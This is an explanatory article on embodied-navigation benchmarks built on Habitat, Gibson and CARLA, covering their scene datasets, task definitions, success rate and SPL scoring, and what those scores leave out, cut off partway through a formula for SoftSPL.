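# Habitat, Gibson and CARLA as navigation benchmarks: what each measures and what their scores leave out

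## What a navigation benchmark consists of

Habitat, Gibson and CARLA are software environments for training and testing embodied agents, which are programs that perceive and act through a real or simulated body, such as a robot or a car. In Habitat and Gibson, the agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings. In CARLA, it drives a car through artificial towns with other vehicles, pedestrians and changing weather. Research groups released all three between 2017 and 2019, for similar reasons. A real robot cannot learn faster than real time, and it can break itself or hurt someone while it is still learning. It also never faces exactly the same conditions twice, which makes it hard for laboratories to compare their results.

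A navigation result depends on five things, and the names Habitat, Gibson and CARLA each cover a different selection of them. None of the three names refers to a single test, though papers report results "on Habitat", "on Gibson" or "on CARLA". The simulator is the software that renders what the agent sees and works out what its actions do. The scene dataset is the collection of 3D buildings or towns that the simulator loads. The task fixes where the agent starts, what it has to reach and when the run ends. The agent has a body of a certain size, certain ways of moving, and sensors. The score is the formula that turns a run into a number. Replacing any one of these while keeping the other four usually changes the number.

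### What the three names cover

*Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) gave the name Gibson to both a database of scans and a simulator. The database covers 572 real buildings with 1,447 floors in total. The simulator renders views of those buildings and connects them to a physics engine, which computes collisions and gravity. Stanford continued the simulator as iGibson and then OmniGibson, which the *Related Research* page of BEHAVIOR, Stanford's benchmark of household chores, lists as a single series. iGibson's developers offer the scans as a separate download. A paper with results "on Gibson" may therefore have used Gibson's buildings inside another simulator, very often Habitat.

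Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), a team centred on Facebook AI Research, built Habitat partly to avoid this kind of bundling. In *Habitat*, they objected that existing platforms tied task, simulator and dataset together, and gave the Gibson simulator and the Gibson scans as their example. Some platforms also fixed the agent's size and its set of actions in the code. Two groups could therefore work on the same task in the same buildings and still have no fair way to compare their agents. The team built Habitat in layers to separate these parts. Habitat-Sim, the simulator, loads scans from many sources, including Gibson, Matterport3D and Replica, according to the project. A separate library, now called Habitat-Lab, defines the tasks and computes the scores. This let the team train an agent in one set of buildings and test it in another by changing the dataset's name.

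The third use of the name Habitat is for the Habitat Challenge, a yearly competition with its own task definitions. AI Habitat counted 16 teams in 2019 and 45 in 2021. The most recent navigation edition on the project's site is from 2023. The rules changed between editions, so a Habitat Challenge score needs to be cited with its year.

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) came from Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator, with towns, buildings and vehicles that digital artists had made for it, and reported a first set of driving tests. Those tests never became the single CARLA benchmark. The CARLA team now runs an official Leaderboard at version 2.1 and keeps versions 1.0 and 2.0 available. It advises against comparing 2.1 results with 2.0 results because the scoring changed in March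 2025.

Other groups have built their own benchmarks on CARLA, so a CARLA score means little unless the reader knows which benchmark produced it. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) evaluates one driving model on three of them. The official validation routes average 12.4 km, the 36 routes of Longest6 v2 average about 1.5 km, and the 220 routes of Bench2Drive are 150 m long. *BLUE* (2026) also uses three benchmarks, but replaces the official routes with Fail2Drive, a newer benchmark of rare situations.

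### One episode from start to score

An episode is one test run, from a given starting point until the agent stops, time runs out or the run is shut down. In the PointGoal task that Savva and colleagues set up in 2019, for example, the agent must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building.

The simulator places the agent, a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at a random spot on the floor, facing a random direction. The agent receives the goal's position relative to itself, for example five metres ahead and three to the left, but no map. At each step, it receives a colour image, a depth image (the distance to each visible surface), or both, along with its own position and heading from an error-free GPS and compass. It then chooses to turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, move forward 0.25 m, or stop. The simulator moves the agent as far as the walls allow and renders the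 new view.

In an empty room this agent would need three left turns, 23 forward moves and a stop, 27 actions in all. The limit is 500, which leaves room for detours and mistakes. The episode succeeds only if the agent issues the stop action within 0.2 m of the goal, measured along the walkable floor and not through a wall.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argued for requiring a stop action, with which the agent signals that it has reached the goal. In some earlier experiments, the episode ended automatically as a success once the agent came close to the goal, so an agent could succeed by stumbling on the right place without registering that it had arrived. The paper came from a working group of eleven researchers, some of whom helped to build CARLA, Gibson or Habitat.

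The last component of a benchmark is its score. Success rate is the share of episodes that meet the success condition. The working group preferred SPL (success weighted by path length), which lowers a successful agent's score for taking a longer route than it needed.

A CARLA episode follows the same cycle. In the 2017 tests, the agent received camera images and readings such as speed, and its action was three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. A route planner directed it left, right or straight on at each junction. The car succeeded if it reached its destination within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h, which is a little over four and a half minutes for the average 770 m trip in the first town. The benchmark logged collisions and driving on the pavement, but these did not end the episode or turn a success into a failure. The Leaderboard's driving score does take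 them into account, by multiplying the share of the route that the car covers by a penalty for its infractions.

An agent's sensors can matter as much as how it learned. Savva and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network with different sensors and tested it in Gibson buildings. It reached an SPL of 0.46 with a colour camera and 0.79 with a depth camera. Those are early figures, and the best colour-camera entry in AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* (2019) reached 0.805 on that competition's own test. Anderson and colleagues had already recommended in 2018 that every paper state what sensory input its agent receives, including any assumption of perfect positioning.

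The rules vary more in driving. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* divide entrants into a SENSORS track and a MAP track. In the qualifying round, they allow a car four cameras, two radars and one lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The model in *PlanT 2.0* uses none of these sensors. It is a privileged agent, meaning it gets the true positions of objects from the simulator, so its score doesn't reflect the difficulty of detecting them.

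The agent's body also affects which routes it can take. Xia and colleagues give the example of the gap under a door, which a human-sized agent should learn to ignore but a mouse-sized one could use.

### What the agent has to reach

Anderson and colleagues also sorted navigation tasks by goal. In PointGoal the goal is a location. In ObjectGoal it is any object of a named category, such as a refrigerator, and in AreaGoal it is a type of place, such as a kitchen. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) illustrates PointGoal with "Go 5m north, 3m west relative to start" and ObjectGoal with "find a chair".

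PointGoal, ObjectGoal and AreaGoal differ in the knowledge the agent needs. A PointGoal agent with a perfect compass always knows which way the goal lies, but has to get around the furniture and walls in between. An ObjectGoal agent has no direction to follow. It has to recognise a refrigerator, say, when one comes into view, and it does better if it has learned that refrigerators are in kitchens. AreaGoal requires similar background knowledge about rooms. *Deep Learning for Embodied Visual Navigation Research* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls this task RoomGoal, in which the agent succeeds by stopping anywhere inside the right room. It has had less attention as a competition task, and the Habitat challenges of 2019, 2020 and 2023 did not include it.

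The agent usually receives its goal as a set of coordinates or a category label, but the goal can also be a sentence or a photograph. AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023) paired ObjectGoal with a task in which the agent receives a picture of one particular object and must find that object, not another of the same kind.

CARLA's destinations are also points, but unlike in PointGoal, the Leaderboard gives the car a description of its route, so finding the way is largely done before the car moves. The car still has to drive that route without hitting anything or breaking traffic rules. A good CARLA score is therefore evidence of driving along a known road, rather than of finding the way through an unknown building as in PointGoal.

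| | Gibson | Habitat | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Stanford University and UC Berkeley | Facebook AI Research (now Meta) with universities and Intel Labs | Intel Labs, Toyota Research Institute, Computer Vision Center |
| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Kind of world | Scans of 572 real buildings | Scans of real buildings from several datasets, including Gibson's | Artist-made towns with traffic |
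| Agent body | Any imported robot model, e.g. a wheeled robot, a humanoid or a drone | A cylinder in 2019; a model of the Stretch robot in 2023 | A car |
| Usual tasks | Reaching a near or distant target, going down stairs | PointGoal, ObjectGoal, finding a pictured object | Following a route through traffic |
| Usual score | Reward in the original experiments; success rate and SPL in Habitat | Success rate and SPL | Driving score |

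### Closed loops, open loops and training

All the tests described so far are closed-loop, meaning the agent's actions change what it meets next. In open-loop testing, researchers compare the agent's output with a recording. nuScenes is a common source of driving recordings. *CLEAR* (2026) describes it as 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, filmed by six cameras on a car.

Open-loop tests are easy to run, but they cannot show what an error leads to. If a program steered slightly too far left at every moment on a real road, it would soon be in the wrong lane. In a recording, the next frame still shows the view from a well-placed car, so the program's errors never add up. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) write in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that strong open-loop results have not yet led to reliable gains in closed-loop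 driving. In closed-loop competitions, the organisers cannot hand out a fixed set of test images, because the images depend on what each agent does. Entrants to the Habitat Challenge therefore uploaded their code instead of a file of answers.

Agents mostly learn through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Savva and colleagues gave 10 points for reaching the goal and one point for each metre of progress, and subtracted 0.01 for every step. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of human driving.

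### Why the test scenes are new

An agent trained for millions of steps in one building may have learned details specific to that building, such as where its doors are or which wallpaper leads to the stairs. Testing it in the same building doesn't show whether it can navigate in others, so designers usually keep some scenes out of training for use in testing.

The 2017 CARLA experiments show how much the choice of test environment can matter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agents in Town 1, then tested them on new trips in Town 1 and in Town 2. On the hardest task, driving among cars and pedestrians, the imitation-learning agent completed 83% of episodes in Town 1 and 38% in Town 2. In Town 1 with weather it hadn't trained in, it completed 82%. The team attributed the gap between towns to the agent having trained in several kinds of weather but only one town, with one set of textures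 and 3D models. Agents have improved since. Koran and colleagues describe current ones as nearly perfect in simple scenarios, though they still collide often in harder ones.

Navigation benchmarks usually divide their scenes into three groups. Agents learn in the training scenes, researchers compare versions of an agent in the validation scenes, and they measure the final result in the test scenes. Anderson and colleagues split the full Gibson set into 402, 85 and 85 buildings. Teams can still tune an agent to a hidden test set by submitting many times and keeping the version that scores best, so the 2023 Habitat Challenge allowed each team only five attempts on the scenes that decided the winner.

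A test building can be new to an agent to different degrees. Anderson and colleagues describe agents that enter with no preparation, agents that first receive a recorded tour, and agents that may explore the building for a fixed distance, such as 500 m, before the test. They accept all three as long as researchers report how much exposure the agent had.

CARLA's benchmarks differ in whether they keep training and evaluation towns separate. Koran and colleagues note that the official Leaderboard's training routes are in Town 12 and its validation routes are in Town 13. According to *CLEAR*, Bench2Drive draws its 220 routes from Towns 1 to 15, so an agent trained on the official Town 12 routes can be tested partly in a town it trained in.

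## Scanned buildings as test worlds: Gibson and Habitat

Most of the buildings in Gibson and Habitat are 3D models of real ones. *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes the scanning process for 90 buildings, most of them private homes. An operator sets up a tripod with three colour cameras and three depth cameras, pointing slightly up, level and slightly down. The rig turns to six positions and takes a photograph with each colour camera at every position, while the depth cameras record throughout. This gives 18 colour images with matching depth images, which together make one panorama. The operator then moves the tripod about 2.5 m and repeats the process until the panoramas cover the whole walkable floor. Glass and mirrors give false depth readings, so the operator marks windows and mirrors by hand in a tablet app.

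Software then works out the camera's position and direction for every image and builds a single textured mesh, a surface of connected triangles coloured from the photographs. Chang and colleagues had no independent record of the true camera positions, so they judged by eye that matching points on a surface usually lie within 1 cm of each other, with rare errors of 10 cm or more. A 10 cm error in the position of a door frame matters for an agent 20 cm wide.

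Once the mesh exists, a simulator can place a virtual camera anywhere inside it. For each pixel, it finds the triangle the camera would see and records the triangle's colour in the colour image and its distance in the depth image. The agent also needs a floor, which Gibson and Habitat handle differently.

### Gibson's renderer and the Goggles network

Gibson's 572 buildings cover 211,000 m² and include offices, garages, gyms, hospitals and a few stadiums as well as homes. The scans came from several kinds of scanner, with roughly one panorama for every 5 to 10 m² of floor. Xia and colleagues decided against rendering colour images directly from the meshes because small or shiny objects often came out deformed or missing.

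Gibson uses view synthesis, which builds a new view out of the original photographs. The simulator picks the panoramas nearest to the agent's camera and uses the recorded depth to turn their pixels into coloured points in space. It projects these points into the new view and compares them with the mesh, discarding any point whose depth is off by more than 10 cm, since a wall or a piece of furniture should be hiding it. It then blends the remaining points, favouring panoramas that supply more of them in that part of the image. An 18-layer neural network, trained on pairs of such images and real photographs, corrects the gaps, stitching marks and bent objects that remain.

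The repaired images still didn't look like photographs. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a second network, Goggles, to make real photographs look like Gibson's renderings. A robot trained in Gibson would run its camera images through Goggles so that they resembled the images it had learned from.

To test this, the team trained networks to estimate depth from a single colour image. A network trained on the repaired renderings had an average error of 1.56 m on real photographs and 0.92 m on the same kind of photographs seen through Goggles. Goggles therefore closed most of the gap with a network trained and tested on real photographs, which had an error of 0.86 m. Repairing the renderings without using Goggles did not help, since a network trained on the unrepaired renderings had an error of 1.03 m on real photographs.

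The two networks in Goggles also learned to erase lamps from both renderings and photographs, because lamps are thin and shiny and scans rarely capture them. They usually turn the view through a window white. These changes do little harm to an agent that only has to avoid walls, but an agent told to find a lamp would not be able to see one.

Xia and colleagues also gave a trained navigation agent a rendering and a photograph taken from the same spot, and compared its outputs. The outputs differed less with Goggles than without (0.204 against 0.300). No robot drove in these tests, and the team called real robots the ultimate test of the method.

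### Physics and the first Gibson tasks

Gibson uses the PyBullet physics engine, which applies friction between the robot and the building's mesh. Scans contain no information about materials, so a tiled floor and a carpet get the same default friction.

The 2018 experiments compared agents that received images with agents that knew only their own position and heading and the direction of the target. In the first task, a wheeled robot had to reach a nearby target and lost reward each time it hit furniture. After 150 training episodes, the agent with images collected more reward and had learned to steer around obstacles. In the second task, the target was much farther away and always in the same place, and only the agent with images learned to reach it, after about 1,700 episodes. In the third, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk down a staircase without flipping over. The agent with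 images learned more slowly, but did 70% better when the team shifted the start and the target slightly.

These results show that the agents used what they saw. However, the results are rewards from a few training runs rather than success rates in unfamiliar buildings, so they are not a benchmark in the way Habitat's later tests are.

Gibson's view synthesis did not last. *Habitat-GS* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from Gibson's, lists Gibson's successor, iGibson, among the simulators that render textured meshes. iGibson's developers turned to rooms with objects that a robot can move. OmniGibson, the latest in the series, runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse platform. Gibson's scans were used in navigation testing for longer than its renderer was, mainly because Habitat could load them.

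### Why Habitat's speed mattered

Habitat renders the mesh directly, which leaves in the faults that Gibson's networks were meant to repair but makes it much faster. Gibson produced 30.6 frames a second on one graphics card when rendering colour and depth images of 256 by 256 pixels. Savva and colleagues measured 1,042 frames a second for Habitat at the same image size on an older card, and 1,774 with five copies of the simulator sharing that card.

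An agent that learns by reinforcement needs a new image after every step, so rendering speed limits how much experience it can collect. The 2019 Habitat agents trained for 75 million steps. Rendering alone would take about 28 days at 30.6 frames a second and about 20 hours at 1,042. Later agents trained for 1.5 billion steps, which would take a year and a half at the slower speed and 17 days at the faster one.

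Whether a trained agent outperforms a classical method can depend on how long it trains. In Gibson's buildings, the agent with a depth camera needed about 10 million training steps to match a classical method that builds a map and plans on it, and in Matterport3D's it needed about 30 million. An earlier comparison stopped at 5 million steps and found the classical method better. Savva and colleagues point out that they would have concluded the same if they had stopped there.

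Some of the speed comes from drawing the colour image, depth image and object labels in one pass instead of three. Some also comes from leaving the finished images in the graphics card's memory, where the neural network can read them. With small colour images and one copy of the simulator, this raised the rate to 4,538 frames a second, from 2,346 when the images went through the main processor. Requesting object labels in Matterport3D buildings cut the rate to below 500, because the labels sit on a separate and much more detailed mesh.

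AI Habitat describes its philosophy as putting simulation speed ahead of the range of things it can simulate. The 2019 version had no physics engine, so nothing could fall, roll or tip over. The agent was an upright cylinder that moved in fixed steps. The developers have since added Bullet, the engine behind the PyBullet library that Gibson uses, to simulate objects and jointed robots.

Habitat-Sim converts each building into a scene graph, a tree of regions and objects, so the same code can move agents and draw images whichever dataset the building came from.

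### The navigation mesh

Habitat was built without a physics engine, so it uses a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where the agent's body fits, to decide where the agent can go. The software keeps the surfaces that are flat enough to stand on and have enough headroom, then trims a margin as wide as the body's radius from every wall and obstacle. The centre of the agent's cylindrical body can be anywhere in the remaining area. An 80 cm doorway leaves a strip 60 cm wide for a body with a radius of 10 cm, but a body with a radius of 45 cm can't pass through it, so each body size needs its own map.

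Habitat uses this map to choose the start and goal of each episode and to measure the shortest route between them, which later goes into the score. It also checks each move against the map. If a step would leave the map, the agent stops short or slides along the edge, depending on the settings.

An error in the scan can change the task as well as the picture. A crack in the scanned floor that a person would not notice can split the map in two and make the rooms on the far side unreachable. Savva and colleagues gave this as a main reason for filtering Gibson's buildings. They rated all 572 by hand from 0 to 5 and kept the 106 that scored 4 or more, which meant no holes, good reconstruction and negligible texture problems. Most work that reports Habitat results "on Gibson" uses this subset, less than a fifth of the original.

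The map can also include routes that a real robot could not take. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an indoor and outdoor benchmark with a simulated walking robot, draws candidate routes from a navigation mesh, has the robot walk them, and discards those the robot cannot complete.

### Scene sets in use

Among the scan sets that Habitat can load, *The Replica Dataset* (2019) is small but has unusually detailed surfaces and working mirrors. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021), from the Habitat team, released the largest set in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, with scans of 1,000 buildings in 38 countries and about 10,600 rooms. Fifteen volunteers rated a larger pool of candidate scans for holes, realistic furnishing and the number of closed doors, and three experts made the final choice, which together took more than 800 hours.

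Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared HM3D with earlier sets. They measured navigable area with Habitat's navigation mesh for a body with a 10 cm radius. To assess realism, they rendered images from each set in Habitat and compared them with real photographs from Gibson's buildings using FID, a statistical measure on which lower numbers mean a closer match. Real photographs from Matterport3D's buildings score 11.2 against the Gibson photographs, so images of other buildings cannot be expected to reach zero.

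| Scene set | Scenes | Navigable area (m²) | FID against Gibson photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 18 | 560 | 34.9 |
| RoboTHOR (artist-made) | 75 | 750 | 157.6 |
| Matterport3D | 90 | 30,220 | 43.8 |
| Gibson, all | 571 | 81,840 | 39.3 |
| Gibson, rated 4 or more | 106 | 7,180 | 27.4 |
| HM3D | 1,000 | 112,500 | 20.5 |

Images rendered from HM3D look more like the photographs of Gibson's buildings than images rendered from Gibson's own scans do. The table covers Gibson's meshes as Habitat renders them, without the original simulator's view synthesis.

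Layout is harder to compare. Xia and colleagues measured navigation complexity, the largest ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance between any two points, and gave Gibson 5.98. Ramakrishnan and colleagues set out to use the same measure but got 14.25 for the same buildings. Both found Matterport3D more complex than Gibson, which suggests the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

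Agents trained in HM3D buildings reached the goal in every Gibson test episode, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested retiring those episodes. HM3D is still a standard test set five years after its release. *MarvisNav*, an October 2026 paper on finding objects, uses it in its experiments. Wu and colleagues list one widely used object-finding benchmark that uses 120 HM3D buildings, and others that use Matterport3D's 90 buildings. For their own work, they chose 100 homes, shops, hospitals and offices from another collection, GRScenes, and ran them in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim instead of Habitat.

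Synthetic homes are the main alternative to scans. Artists or programs assemble them from separate models of furniture, so a chair can move and a cupboard can open. Habitat supports these homes, including ReplicaCAD, in which artists rebuilt Replica's rooms with separate objects. Habitat simulates a robot there at more than 8,000 steps a second, according to AI Habitat. RoboTHOR's homes have very few missing surfaces, but the table shows how much their images differ from photographs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that synthetic sets tend to reuse objects across homes, which makes them less varied than real ones.

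Habitat is changing slowly. The newest release of Habitat-Lab, version 0.3.3, was more than a year old in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. It consists mostly of bug fixes, the removal of old code and a move to a different automated testing service. The latest test build of the simulator on the *habitat-sim* download page is dated 27 February 2026. Researchers still build on Habitat, but recent additions such as Habitat-GS have come from outside groups.

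### What a scan leaves out

A scan records a building's surfaces as they were on one day. A chair, the rug under it and the floor become one continuous mesh, with nothing to mark where the chair ends. People can add object labels afterwards. For Matterport3D, crowd workers painted the triangles of each object and named it, and ten experts corrected their work, producing 50,811 labelled objects. Gibson's buildings had no such labels at release. Labels identify which triangles belong to a chair, but the chair still cannot move, and the mesh has no floor underneath it.

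Doors in the scans stay open or closed, as the operator left them. Closed doors act as permanent walls and can seal off rooms, which is why the HM3D volunteers counted them. The scans also contain no people or pets, and no new obstacles appear, such as a bag left in the hallway. An agent trained in them never has to check whether a passage that was free a minute ago is still free.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured faults in the surfaces of scanned buildings. They placed a virtual camera in every square metre of navigable floor, pointed it in four directions and counted the pixels that had no surface behind them or no colour. They called a view defective if more than 5% of its pixels had either fault. In HM3D, fewer than 5% of views were defective in 560 of the 1,000 buildings, compared with 175 of 571 in Gibson. In six of Replica's 18 scenes, about 80% of views were defective because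 the ceilings are missing.

By this measure, 44% of the buildings in the best large set still have a noticeable share of faulty views. An agent might see through a hole into the next room and learn to use a clue that no real building has. The measure detects missing surfaces but not surfaces the scanner put in the wrong position, such as a table leg merged into a solid block. Misplaced surfaces can also affect the navigation mesh.

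### Buildings made of coloured blobs

Gaussian splatting, a newer way of reconstructing a place, represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs instead of a mesh of triangles. Each blob has its own position, size, orientation and colour. Software adjusts the blobs until the cloud, seen from each original camera position, matches the photograph taken there. To render a new view, the graphics card projects the blobs onto the image and blends them. This preserves fine detail and reflections better than a mesh does.

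Xia, Xu and colleagues built this into Habitat. They asked 88 people to rank sets of images from blob scenes and HM3D meshes by realism. The blob image ranked higher in 61.9% of the pairwise comparisons. The two groups came from different buildings, so the preference may partly reflect the rooms rather than the rendering.

They also trained PointGoal agents for 50 million steps on different mixtures of the two kinds of scene. The agent trained only on meshes succeeded in 59.0% of episodes in unfamiliar mesh buildings and 61.3% in unfamiliar blob buildings. An agent trained on 20 mesh scenes and 80 blob scenes reached 59.6% and 79.6%. One trained only on blobs reached 53.0% and 70.7% and was still improving when training ended. Mixing blob scenes into the training set improved success in blob buildings but hardly changed it in mesh buildings.

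The extra realism slows training. During training on one graphics card, Habitat produced 164 frames a second with an HM3D mesh, 121 with a scene of a million blobs and 51 with five million. Whole floors can need very large clouds of blobs, and *NavGSim* (2026) handles them by dividing the space into regions and drawing each at several levels of detail.

Blobs also have no surface for an agent to bump into. *NavArena* (2026) points out that a finished cloud does not indicate where an agent can walk, which moves would end in a collision or which goals it can reach. NavArena therefore calculates a floor map from the cloud. Habitat-GS uses the blobs only for the images and keeps Habitat's ordinary navigation mesh for movement. Any mismatch between the blobs and the mesh can put an invisible obstacle in the agent's path or let it pass through something it can see.

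## Success rate and path efficiency

Papers on navigation in scanned buildings usually report success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL). Only SPL uses the shortest route, which Habitat measures on its navigation mesh.

Success rate is the share of episodes that succeed, which normally means that the agent stopped within a set distance of the goal. SPL starts from the same yes-or-no result and scales each success by how direct the route was:

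$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

Here N is the number of episodes, and S_i is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed. The shortest-path distance from start to goal is ℓ_i, and p_i is the distance the agent travelled. A successful episode scores 1 if the agent takes the shortest route and 0.5 if it travels twice that distance. A failed episode scores 0 regardless of the agent's path. The average lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

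The denominator is the larger of the two lengths because an agent can succeed without walking the whole way. If it stops 0.2 m short of a goal 5 m away, it has walked 4.8 m, and dividing 5 by 4.8 would give it a score of 1.04. Taking the larger length caps the score at 1, so SPL can never exceed the success rate. *EffiNav* (2026) notes that the two are equal only when every successful route is the shortest one.

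### Why the field settled on SPL

Papers before 2018 combined measures of navigation, such as how close the agent got to its goal and how long it took, in different ways. Anderson and colleagues wanted one primary number for comparing agents. They based it on a yes-or-no judgment of success and measured all distances along the floor.

"On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents" calls SPL "rather stringent" and suggests that 0.5 would be a good score in reasonably complex buildings that the agent has not seen before. It says that human subjects would give a more reliable reference for each dataset. It also encourages researchers to report other measures alongside SPL: contacts with obstacles, time and energy spent, the distance left to the goal, SPL at several success radii, and the spread of route efficiency across episodes.

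Two agents can have the same SPL but suit different uses. Suppose each attempts four episodes, and the shortest path is 10 m every time. Agent A reaches the goal twice by the shortest path and fails twice, so its SPL is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Agent B reaches the goal all four times but travels 20 m each time, so its SPL is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Someone who needs a robot to fetch medicine would choose B, since A fails half the time. Someone whose robot has a nearly empty battery might prefer A.

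Real agents show the same trade-off. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists results on 100 instruction-following episodes in Habitat, where the agent has to walk a route from a written description. Two of the systems, O2C-Nav and EvoNav, run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. O2C-Nav succeeds more often, 49.3% against 43.0%, but EvoNav has the higher SPL, 0.378 against 0.309.

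*EffiNav* separates the two effects by dividing SPL by the success rate, which gives the average efficiency of successful episodes. Agent A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.5; EvoNav gets 0.88 and O2C-Nav 0.63. However, each agent's average covers a different set of episodes, so an agent that finds only nearby goals can look very efficient.

### What the formula leaves out

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), a set of recommendations from a second working group, lists problems with SPL that specialists knew about but others might not. One is that SPL scores all failures the same. An agent that travels 30 m and stops a centimetre outside the success radius scores 0, and so does an agent that never moves.

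This also makes the score noisy. Suppose an agent follows almost perfect routes but, because its wheels slip, ends up just inside the radius half the time and just outside it the other half. Each episode then scores about 1 or 0. Over 100 episodes, the average would fall outside the range 0.45 to 0.55 in roughly one run out of three, though the agent behaves almost identically each time. Batra and colleagues also observed high variance in practice, particularly when the agent's movements were noisy, and concluded that researchers need many test episodes. General-purpose models add another kind of variation. When Dai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra three times on the same 100 tasks, at its highest reasoning setting, it succeeded in 79, 81 and 84 of them.

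Turning on the spot doesn't lower path efficiency, because it adds nothing to the distance travelled. An agent can turn a full circle before every step and still get a perfect score. At 10 degrees a second, a common speed in Habitat experiments, one full turn takes 36 seconds, in which the same agent could have covered 9 m.

Success rate and SPL also ignore how fast an agent moves and how long it spends computing, since the simulator waits for its next action. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe an ObjectGoal system in which one model describes what is in view and another chooses the action. Replacing the first model with GPT-6 Astra raised success from 78.6% to 81.4%, in a test where both versions received the true distance to the goal, but it also raised the time per step from 1.0 second to between 9.3 and 16.6 seconds.

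The formula also has no term for contact, so scraping along walls lowers an agent's score only if it lengthens the route.

The same detour lowers SPL more on a short route than on a long one. Two extra metres give an SPL of 0.67 on a 4 m route and 0.91 on a 20 m route. Batra and colleagues therefore warn against comparing SPL between datasets whose routes differ much in length. The task affects SPL at least as much as route length does. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, measured an SPL of 0.866 for a PointGoal agent with perfect positioning. On ObjectGoal, *SkillNav* (2026) reports 0.255 in Matterport3D's buildings and 0.432 in HM3D's, and presents these as the best results so far. SPL penalises such search tasks heavily because no agent can know the shortest path to an object it has yet to find.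 The level of 0.5 that Anderson and colleagues proposed is now poor for PointGoal but still ambitious for much of ObjectGoal.

Papers can also average over different sets of episodes, which changes N. *OpenFrontier* (2026) leaves out episodes for which Habitat finds no walkable route to the target, and *SkillNav* leaves out episodes in one version of HM3D that have faulty labels or maps. Both choices are reasonable.

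### How close counts as arriving

Success rate and SPL both depend on the success radius, the distance from the goal within which a stop counts. Anderson and colleagues recommended a default of twice the width of the agent's body, which is 0.4 m for a body 0.2 m wide. Habitat's PointGoal tests have been stricter, with a radius of one body width. Savva and colleagues used 0.2 m for a body 0.2 m wide in 2019. Later tests modelled a wider robot and allowed 0.36 m, which *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) describes as twice the robot's radius. *NavOL* (2026) accepts a stop within 1 m, but it also fails any episode in which the robot gets stuck after a collision.

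In ObjectGoal the goal has a size and a shape, so success can't be defined as distance to a single point. Batra and colleagues proposed four conditions: the agent must issue the stop action, stand where its body fits, be within 1 m of the object's surface, and be able to see the object from there. Habitat counts the object as visible if the agent could see it by turning or by tilting its camera. To speed up the check, the 2020 Habitat Challenge stored a grid of valid viewpoints around each object and required the agent to stop within 0.1 m of one of them.

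Batra and colleagues described 1 m as a starting point that researchers might tighten over time. Six years later, *OpenFrontier* still gives Habitat's rule as 1.0 m. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) uses a margin of 0.1 m around a viewpoint for HM3D and Matterport3D, and 0.25 m for HM3D-OVON, which has 379 object categories.

Small differences in such rules can change results substantially. Liu and colleagues rescored several systems with a rule that requires the object to fill more than 5% of the image from the viewpoint, and removed episodes with wrong labels. On HM3D's six-category test, Uni-NaVid's success rate fell from 62.5% to 49.0%, while that of Liu and colleagues' own system rose slightly from 83.0% to 83.6%. The gap between the two widened from 20.5 to 34.6 points.

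Instruction following has the most lenient success radius, typically 3 m according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). In many homes, an agent 3 m from the goal can be in the wrong part of the room, or even in the next room if the benchmark measures distance in a straight line, as the survey defines it. Dai and colleagues measure it along the floor.

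A wide success radius also makes SPL more lenient. On a 10 m route with a 3 m radius, an agent can succeed after walking 7 m, so it can take up to 3 m of detours and still score a perfect 1, because the formula compares its path with the full 10 m. With a 0.2 m radius, it can take only 0.2 m of detours. ObjectGoal allows almost none, because Batra and colleagues measure the shortest path only to the nearest valid stopping place.

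In each run, between 10 and 13 of GPT-6-Astra's failures ended at least 5 m from the goal. Widening the success radius from 3 m to 5 m would therefore have added at most 11 successes per 100 tasks.

### Giving credit to failed episodes

Datta and colleagues proposed SoftSPL after working on PointGoal agents without the error-free GPS and compass. Such an agent gets the goal's coordinates once, at the start, and then has to estimate its own position from what it sees. It often walks to roughly the right place and stops slightly too early or too late. SoftSPL replaces the yes-or-no result with the share of the distance that the agent has closed:

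$$\text{SoftSPL} = \frac{d_0-d_T}{d_0}\cdot\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ \ell)}$$

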